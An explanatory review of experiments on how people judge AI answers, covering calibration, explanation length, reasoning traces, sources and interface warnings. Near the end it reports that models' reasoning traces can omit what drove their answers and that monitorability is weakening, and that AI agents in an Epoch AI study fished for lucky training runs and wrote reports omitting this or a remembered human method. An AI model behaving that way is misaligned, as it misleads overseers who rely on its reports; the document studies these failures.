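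The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. But Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and Prinster's experiment ran on a website, which could not reproduce the pressure of a working clinic. Radiologists with a long list of patients may check the AI's answers less than the participants did, so these experiments may understate how often radiologists would accept a wrong one.

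## Long and confident explanations from language models

Unlike a radiologist who can compare a chatbot's reasons with the scan, most people who ask a chatbot a question have nothing to check its reasons against, because they are asking about something they don't know. They have to judge the answer from the text around it, which is often long and fluent and rarely mentions how likely the answer is to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge answers this way.

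### Judging an answer from its explanation

The six main experiments had 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most experiments on explanations never collect such a direct estimate of what an AI can do. In four of the experiments, GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. In the other two, GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Much better models have since replaced all three.

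The researchers also measured the models' own confidence as probabilities, which participants never saw. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

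To score calibration, the researchers used the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the ratings into bins, such as 80 to 100 percent, and compared the average rating in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of ratings in the bin) × |average rating − share right|

Suppose Ruth rates ten of a chatbot's answers. She gives six of them 90 percent, and four of those are right. She gives the other four 60 percent, and two of those are right:

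ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18

A perfect ECE score is 0. The formula omits the direction of each error, so a high score can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

For discrimination they used the AUC (area under the curve), calculated over every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one:

AUC = (pairs where the right answer has the higher rating + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

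Ruth's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 8 pairs, and the ratings are equal in 12. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (8 + 6) ÷ 24, or 0.58.

In three of the experiments, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their discrimination was about as poor as Ruth's.

| Model | ECE of the model's confidence | ECE of readers' ratings | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' ratings |
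|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

When one answer was right and another was wrong, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four, and readers' ratings were higher for it about six times in ten. The models' confidence therefore held information about likely mistakes that readers did not get from the explanations. People who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at judging answers about it. All 122 people saw explanations, so the table cannot show whether they would have judged answers without explanations better or worse.

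### Longer explanations

The other three experiments, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Some were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some were only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with no reasons. Each length came in "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" wordings. Different participants saw the same question in different versions, so the differences between versions cannot be due to some questions being harder.

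People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The paper reports the evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the results are if there is a difference than if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and over 100 for short explanations compared with bare statements.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the results were about four times more likely if length made no difference to this ability than if it did. The researchers assigned the wordings without regard to the model's real confidence, so a wrong answer was as likely to come with "I am sure" as a right one. This is probably why both AUCs were lower than with the default explanations.

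Nobody in these experiments saw an anchor, so the length effect is evidence that explanations can distort estimates without one. It is less clear whether people responded to the number of words or to the facts they contained. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied detail (citations, facts and statistics) and confidence separately in an experiment with 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs but reversed them less often. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found in an experiment with about 400 people that the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much it persuaded them, though the researchers did not vary length on its own. Both experiments measured persuasion, and people can find an answer persuasive without raising their estimate of the AI that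 wrote it.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The wording had a strong effect in all three experiments. People gave "I am not sure" answers lower ratings than "somewhat sure" ones, and "somewhat sure" answers lower ratings than "sure" ones. A developer could therefore use the wording to tell readers how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple rule with two thresholds, which for GPT-3.5 were 0.65 and 0.75:

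- "not sure" if the model's confidence is 0.65 or lower
- "somewhat sure" if it is above 0.65 and up to 0.75
- "sure" if it is above 0.75

No participant used a system that followed this rule. The researchers simulated one afterward by keeping only the ratings where a participant happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. If GPT-3.5's confidence in an answer was 0.40, for example, they kept the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure" and dropped the others.

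| Model | ECE, default explanations | ECE, matched wording | AUC, default explanations | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording brought readers much closer to the models on both measures, but the gain shown in the table is somewhat too large because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to test the rule. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.65 and its ECE was 0.20, so the improvement was a little over half as large as in the table.

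Changing the wording also changed the reasons given. To get a "not sure" version, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and the explanation sometimes undermined the answer. In one case GPT-3.5 correctly chose A, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by giving D as the correct answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations in more or less confident language. The improvements were similar, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so they did not depend on the original prompting method.

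The simulation cannot show how people would respond to months of consistent hedging. They might learn how informative the hedges are and rely on them more, or stop noticing them.

Better discrimination did not lead to better answers either. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy, because people who learn that an answer is doubtful still don't know which of the other three is right.

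Readers also interpret the same phrases differently. According to Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80 percent, while people take it to mean about 65 percent. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked small groups of native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed when it used particular phrases. They answered with ranges that averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers read less certainty into high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other six languages did.

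Confidence expressed in numbers is not much clearer than confidence expressed in words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators had small effects on opinions of the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors.

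### Did people overestimate the models?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users consistently overestimate how accurate language models are. UC Irvine (2025) repeated the claim in a press release but did not mention how the researchers chose their questions. The researchers spread the questions roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so their sample contained far more low-confidence questions than a random one would.

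GPT-4o mini, for example, was right on 85 percent of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63 percent of the 336 used in the experiments. Someone who knew the first figure and gave every answer an 85 percent chance of being correct would be right on average for ordinary trivia. In the experiments, the same person would overestimate the model by 22 points and have an ECE of 0.22. The participants did better than that, with an ECE of 0.17.

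The paper does not state the participants' average error, which is needed to work out how much of the overestimation the sampling explains. However, a second score, the overconfidence error, puts limits on it. This score counts only the bins where ratings were too high and gives them slightly less weight than the ECE does. The average overestimate is therefore at most the ECE and at least twice the overconfidence error minus the ECE. For GPT-3.5, the lower limit is 2 × 0.220 − 0.264, or about 18 percentage points.

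| Model | Right on the full set | Right on the questions used | Omar's overestimate | Participants' average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 55% | 8 points | 18 to 26 points |
| PaLM2 | 51% | 50% | 1 point | 17 to 29 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 63% | 22 points | 0 to 17 points |

The objection defeats the claim of overestimation for GPT-4o mini, because participants' average rating was at most about 80 percent, which is below the model's accuracy on ordinary trivia. The objection is much weaker for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. Those models did badly on the exam questions even without the sampling, so people did overestimate them on that test.

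The participants may still have had a sound idea of how well the models do on everyday questions, which are easier than professional exams. If GPT-3.5 had correctly answered 80 percent of what people normally asked it, a user who expected the same accuracy in the experiment would have overestimated it by 25 points, about as much as the participants did. Participants could see that the questions were hard and should have lowered their estimates, but people tend not to adjust enough for difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* describes research in which people overestimated their own performance on hard tasks and underestimated it on easy ones. If people judge AI in the same way, an experiment with easy questions might have found that they underestimate it.

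The sampling also makes the comparison with the models' calibration unfair. The researchers selected questions by the model's confidence and deliberately included many on which it was low, but participants had no sign that the mix was unusual.

The objection does not affect the results on length and wording, because they compare versions of the same questions. It also does not affect the finding that readers discriminated poorly. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a belief that the models are generally good cannot explain a score of 0.59. The sampling did not inflate the models' AUCs either. On the full sets of questions, they were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.85, close to or higher than the figures in the experiments.

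### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Many chatbots now cite sources as well as giving reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta got four questions right and four wrong. Participants could open its sources but were not supposed to search the web. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

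| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). This fits the finding that long explanations don't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In preliminary interviews, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers, so they could easily take a good argument as evidence of good reasoning.

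Sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but opened none. But these sources were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's mistakes. A source that seems to support a mistake can do harm, as it did when dermatologists gave up right answers because they thought a document supported CORA's wrong ones.

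Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it did not. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected agreement.

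Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read flawed reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the reasoning left something out, they missed the flaw and reported high agreement or trust in 42 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when it contained a contradiction.

### Newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the Steyvers experiments with current models. The closest test is *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after reading its reasons. Right and wrong answers had equal weight, so a rater could not score well by accepting everything. Across seven models, raters tended to score lower on the more accurate ones, mainly because they had more trouble recognising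 those models' wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible for overly convincing explanations, because developers often train models towards responses that people prefer, and people like long and detailed explanations. Zhu and colleagues studied wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had accepted as correct without seeing the model's reasons. When shown the reasons, raters caught 72 percent of these mistakes in one small model before preference training and 60 percent after it. However, nearly all the raters were language models. In a separate check, 19 students judged 84 percent of answers correctly without reasons and 81 percent with them.

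Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the responses with the lowest model confidence to sound unsure. This barely helped, and hedging every response worked about as well. The result appears to conflict with the simulation of matched wording, but the raters could only call an answer right or wrong. Their ratings would not show the improvement in discrimination when a hedge lowers someone's confidence in an answer from 90 to 60 percent, because that person would still call the answer right.

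Wording that matches a model's confidence can be no more informative than the confidence itself, which has not clearly become more informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical AUCs for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, and all three of the older models fall within that range. A model's stated confidence can be a worse guide than its internal probabilities. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 percent but was right about 82 percent of the time. Training can help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), answers that a model gave with at least 70 percent stated confidence were right 24 percent of the time before calibration training and 78 percent afterwards.

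Even strong models can be far too confident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, but it resolved 10 percent of the problems. Selecting problems this way favours those where the model's estimate is too high, but the gap is very large. A user who has watched a model answer nearly all everyday questions correctly could also overestimate its ability to solve research problems.

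When a model becomes more accurate on ordinary questions, the errors that harm users most change. The table applies the agreement rates from Kim and colleagues to 100 questions, assuming people would keep the same habits with a better model.

| Accuracy of the AI | With explanations: right answers rejected | With explanations: wrong answers accepted | With sources: right answers rejected | With sources: wrong answers accepted |
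|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 41 | 13 | 34 |
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| 98% | 21 | 2 | 26 | 1 |

When the model is 50 percent accurate, most errors come from users trusting it too much, and sources alone work better than explanations alone. Above about 75 percent accuracy, explanations work better because people who see them accept more right answers, even though they also accept more wrong ones. Users of a very accurate model would probably learn to reject fewer of its answers than the table suggests.

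The table counts both kinds of error equally, which would be wrong for a program that checks moles, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary check. Small differences in perceived accuracy also matter more as a model's accuracy approaches 100 percent. If Ruth thinks a 98 percent accurate program is right 99.5 percent of the time, her estimate is only 1.5 points too high, but she expects a quarter as many mistakes as it will make.

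## Reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

A language model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so readers may take the trace for a record of how the model solved the problem and give it more weight than an ordinary justification. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

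### Five ways to present an answer

The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Participants saw an AI's answer to each problem and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning traces are publicly visible, and the researchers chose the problems so that it was right on four of each person's eight.

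Five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers:

- nothing else
- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided justification, written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which received the problem and R1's answer and had to explain why the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

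Palod and colleagues report two error rates that are easy to confuse:

misjudgment = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

People who saw traces accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones. Their misjudgment rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, was 54 percent. Their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54 ÷ (54 + 75), or 41.9 percent. False trust depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right on 90 percent of the problems and people had still accepted 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones, false trust would have been about 7 percent, but misjudgment would still have been 54 percent.

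| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (misjudgment) | Gap in points | False trust | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% | 64.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% | 66.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% | 57.3% |

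### Conclusions that the table does not support

In the table, false trust was highest, at 47.3 percent, when participants saw no explanation. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, since accepting answers at random would produce a figure of 50 percent. But it also implies that the explanations gave participants useful information.

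The paper's main conclusion is that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an explanation only persuaded people, it should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. But one-sided justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which looks like a better ability to tell the two apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide with traces as with two-sided explanations. Summaries also improved both rates slightly, although the paper credits only two-sided explanations with improving both.

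People shown reasoning traces accepted about seven more of every 100 right answers, and about seven more of every 100 wrong ones, than people shown two-sided explanations. Which format is better therefore depends on whether it is worse to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. If the answers were "benign" verdicts on moles, a clinic would probably prefer the two-sided format, because accepting a wrong verdict could mean missing a cancer.

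The last column shows perceived accuracy. All five groups overestimated R1's accuracy, by 7 to 16 points. As with the Steyvers experiments, part of the overestimate could come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included as many wrong answers as right ones.

### What 25 people per group can establish

Each acceptance rate for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements. The standard error of a rate near 50 percent is then

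√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points, so a difference has to be about 14 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. Acceptance of right answers increased by about that much with traces and with one-sided justifications. For wrong answers, the highest and lowest acceptance rates are only 11 points apart, so the experiment provides no firm evidence that any format changed how often people accepted mistakes.

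The evidence on discrimination is weaker still, because it depends on four rates. Traces and two-sided explanations each widened the gap by about 15 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the true improvement could be zero, or it could be more than 30 points. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because they treat eight judgements by the same person as if they came from eight people. Perceived accuracy rose from 57.3 percent with no explanation to 64.5 percent with traces and 66.0 percent with one-sided justifications, but this increase is not statistically significant either.

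The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare every other group with the two-sided group. None compares traces, summaries or one-sided justifications with no explanation, which is the comparison needed to support the claim about increased false trust. Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.93), in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or in acceptance of right ones (p = 0.07).

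Two of the tests favour two-sided explanations. People who saw them judged more answers correctly than people who saw no explanation (60.4 against 53.1 percent, p = 0.032), and had lower odds of accepting a wrong answer than people who saw one-sided justifications (p = 0.017). Both results are fragile. The appendix gives a simpler confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero. The significant results come from a regression that adjusts for repeated judgements by the same person. Such an adjustment usually widens intervals, but here it narrowed them. The regression gives a range of 0.53 to 0.97 for the odds of a correct judgement with no explanation relative to a two-sided one. Calculating the range directly from the counts, as if every judgement were independent, gives 0.50 to 1.11.

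### How arguments against an answer might help

Palod and colleagues compare two-sided explanations to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. A list of objections could also weaken an anchor by reminding users of contrary facts, as feature scores that count against a car might. The experiment did not test this, because everyone who worked on the problems eventually saw R1's answer.

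Objections could also lower acceptance just by making people more sceptical of everything. The paper reproduces a two-sided explanation for an integral that R1 had solved correctly. V3's reasons against the answer were possible mistakes, such as a sign error, with no claim that R1 had made any of them. Objections like these fit almost any answer, so they can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong.

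People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 6 fewer of every 100 right answers and 11 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw one-sided justifications. General scepticism would lower both rates by about the same amount, while specific, accurate objections would mainly lower acceptance of wrong answers. The two drops differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the data are consistent with either cause. Showing another group the same stock warning under every answer could have helped test this. If that group had done as well as the two-sided group, V3's objections would have added nothing beyond a reminder to be careful.

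### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer to the problem, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows how often they then judged R1's answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
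| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer could compare it with R1's, so they didn't much need an explanation. They did worst with traces and two-sided explanations, perhaps because these made them doubt answers they would otherwise have judged correctly. But the two lowest figures in that column could be based on as few as 11 and 13 judgements, so they could easily be due to chance.

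When people did not know the answer, every kind of explanation did better than no explanation. The paper's introduction recommends two-sided explanations for people who are not confident that they can solve a problem. These explanations led to the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust when people thought they might solve the problem, but reasoning traces did slightly better on both measures when people could not solve it at all.

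### Traces that people found unhelpful

After each judgement, people who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5 percent of the traces, 64.0 percent of the summaries, 72.4 percent of the two-sided explanations and 83.0 percent of the one-sided justifications. The one-sided justifications scored higher than the traces R1 had produced while working on the problem, even though a different model had written the justifications without seeing any of R1's reasoning.

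Participants may have been rating how well they could follow the solution, which is easier to judge than how the model found it. The justifications were short and orderly, whereas the trace for the integral repeats one argument several times, breaks off with "But wait", and ends by discussing how to format the answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found the same dislike of R1's traces in four user studies, each of which showed people a single kind of text. R1's traces received lower interpretability ratings and required more mental effort than summaries, later explanations or traces known to be correct.

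Participants seem to have been convinced by the traces they found helpful. They accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they did not, but they judged answers correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8 versus 66.7 percent). Palod and colleagues conclude that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. Another explanation is possible, because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who had just rejected an answer might well call the reasoning behind it unhelpful.

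A confusing trace may also be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. The reported percentages imply that people found the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones. For summaries, the figures were 38 and 34. The difference for traces could be chance, but if it is real, a summary that tidies up a muddled trace would remove that sign.

### Finding the flawed step

A trace could also help people by letting them check each step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in several formats. The tasks were arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, and the researchers inserted one error into some of the texts. The table leaves out a sixth format, a direct answer.

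| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the inserted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| The most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats even though plain steps help them more. The preference is slight, with 13 people choosing the plan format and 11 choosing plain steps. The more important result is that the plan format was just as popular even though people missed far more of the errors in it. A plan may make readers think someone has already worked through the problem, or it may just give them more text to read before they reach the faulty step.

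The false-alarm rates are less informative than the paper suggests. Each person saw each format once in this task, so the percentages come from very few judgements. Rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. The mix of tasks containing errors also differed between formats, because the researchers could insert errors into the factual questions in only two formats.

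This result is compatible with the low ratings for R1's traces, because the texts in this experiment averaged about four steps and were much closer to a worked solution in a textbook than to a raw trace. Spitzer and colleagues also gave radiologists orderly step-by-step reasoning, which improved their diagnoses, partly because it came with better answers. These experiments support showing people short, plain steps, which a developer could do without showing the trace.

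Participants in Lim's experiment knew they were looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read an AI's moral judgement of one scenario, along with the AI's reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Reported an error | Trust in similar judgements |
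|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The paper concludes that users often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely related (r = 0.82), but every kind of flaw also lowered trust significantly. Missing steps lowered it least, probably because most people did not notice them. A missing step raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 percentage points, from 15.5 percent when the reasoning was sound.

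Confident wording lowered the odds that someone would report an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording. It had no detectable effect on trust, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the drop in error reporting.

### Why a trace may not be faithful

Someone could check every step of a trace, find no mistakes, and still be wrong about what the model can do. Suppose Ruth gives a chatbot a photograph of a mole and mentions that a dermatologist thought it looked harmless. The trace discusses the mole's border, colour and size, and the chatbot answers "benign". If the dermatologist's opinion determined the answer, the trace omits the real cause. Ruth would conclude that the chatbot can assess moles from photographs, when it had only repeated what she told it.

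Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and others, 2025) as evidence that traces can be unfaithful in this way. They also cite research that found only a loose relationship between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is. A model can write faulty steps and still reach the right answer, so an error in the trace is a weaker sign of a wrong answer than it would be in a student's homework.

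The content of a reasoning trace does, however, affect a model's output. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the snippets reliably changed the models' answers. The researchers then asked the models to explain the changed answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, the models failed to mention it more than 90 percent of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead.

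A trace can therefore influence an answer without including everything else that did, and the model's later explanation can leave out the trace's influence too. Users are unlikely to notice either omission. Palod and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Sharma and others in which people who saw a single response rated it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

Traces may also come to contain less of the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining and some changes in model design to a greater ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.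 If a model does the hard part of a problem without writing it down, a user who reads the trace might wrongly conclude that the problem was easy for the model, or that the model did not consider something that changed its answer.

### Write-ups that overstate results

When an AI agent works for hours or days, most people will read only its final report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how misleading such a report can be. Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better method for training language models. The group compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable's did not improve performance.

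Both models' write-ups reported inflated results. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it likely that one run would score well by luck. Suppose the score of a useless method varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the true average, so anyone who saw only that score would think the method worked.

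Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they built on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" and that the problem was what they left out.

Epoch's researchers found the problem by checking the results and reading transcripts of the models' work. In one transcript, Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Traces may be unfaithful, but these transcripts contained information that the polished reports had left out. Most users would not have the time or expertise to find it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method during training, achieved the highest score by partly recreating that method, and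 it did not mention this either. A reader who trusted its account would have credited the model with inventing something it had probably remembered.

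## Interface changes meant to correct overreliance

Few users can check an AI's work as closely as Epoch's researchers did. Designers have therefore tried changing what users see and when they see it, so that users check more or can check with less effort. Most experiments on these changes count how often people accept wrong answers. That number can fall because people get better at spotting mistakes, or because they accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

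Suppose the nurses at Ruth's clinic accept 80 percent of the mole program's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. The clinic then adds a warning to the screen, and they accept 60 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by 20 percentage points, but underreliance has risen by the same amount. The table shows how many of 100 answers they would judge correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

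| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly if the program is 50% accurate | Judged correctly if it is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 40% | 70 | 76 |
| With the warning | 60% | 20% | 70 | 64 |
| With better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

The warning made the nurses more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experiment in which half the program's answers were wrong would show no harm from the warning, but in a clinic where the program was 80 percent accurate, the warning would lead to 12 fewer correct judgements in every 100. The clinic might accept that loss to miss fewer cancers, but it could not weigh the loss if it measured only overreliance.

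*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found much the same pattern in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that implied an answer without stating it.

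The changes reduced overreliance, but they generally led people to reject useful advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between these two errors, and only on the logic questions. People took significantly longer to work through the implied answers. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose well.

### Deciding before the advice appears

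People might avoid anchoring on an AI's answer by forming their own judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each one, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

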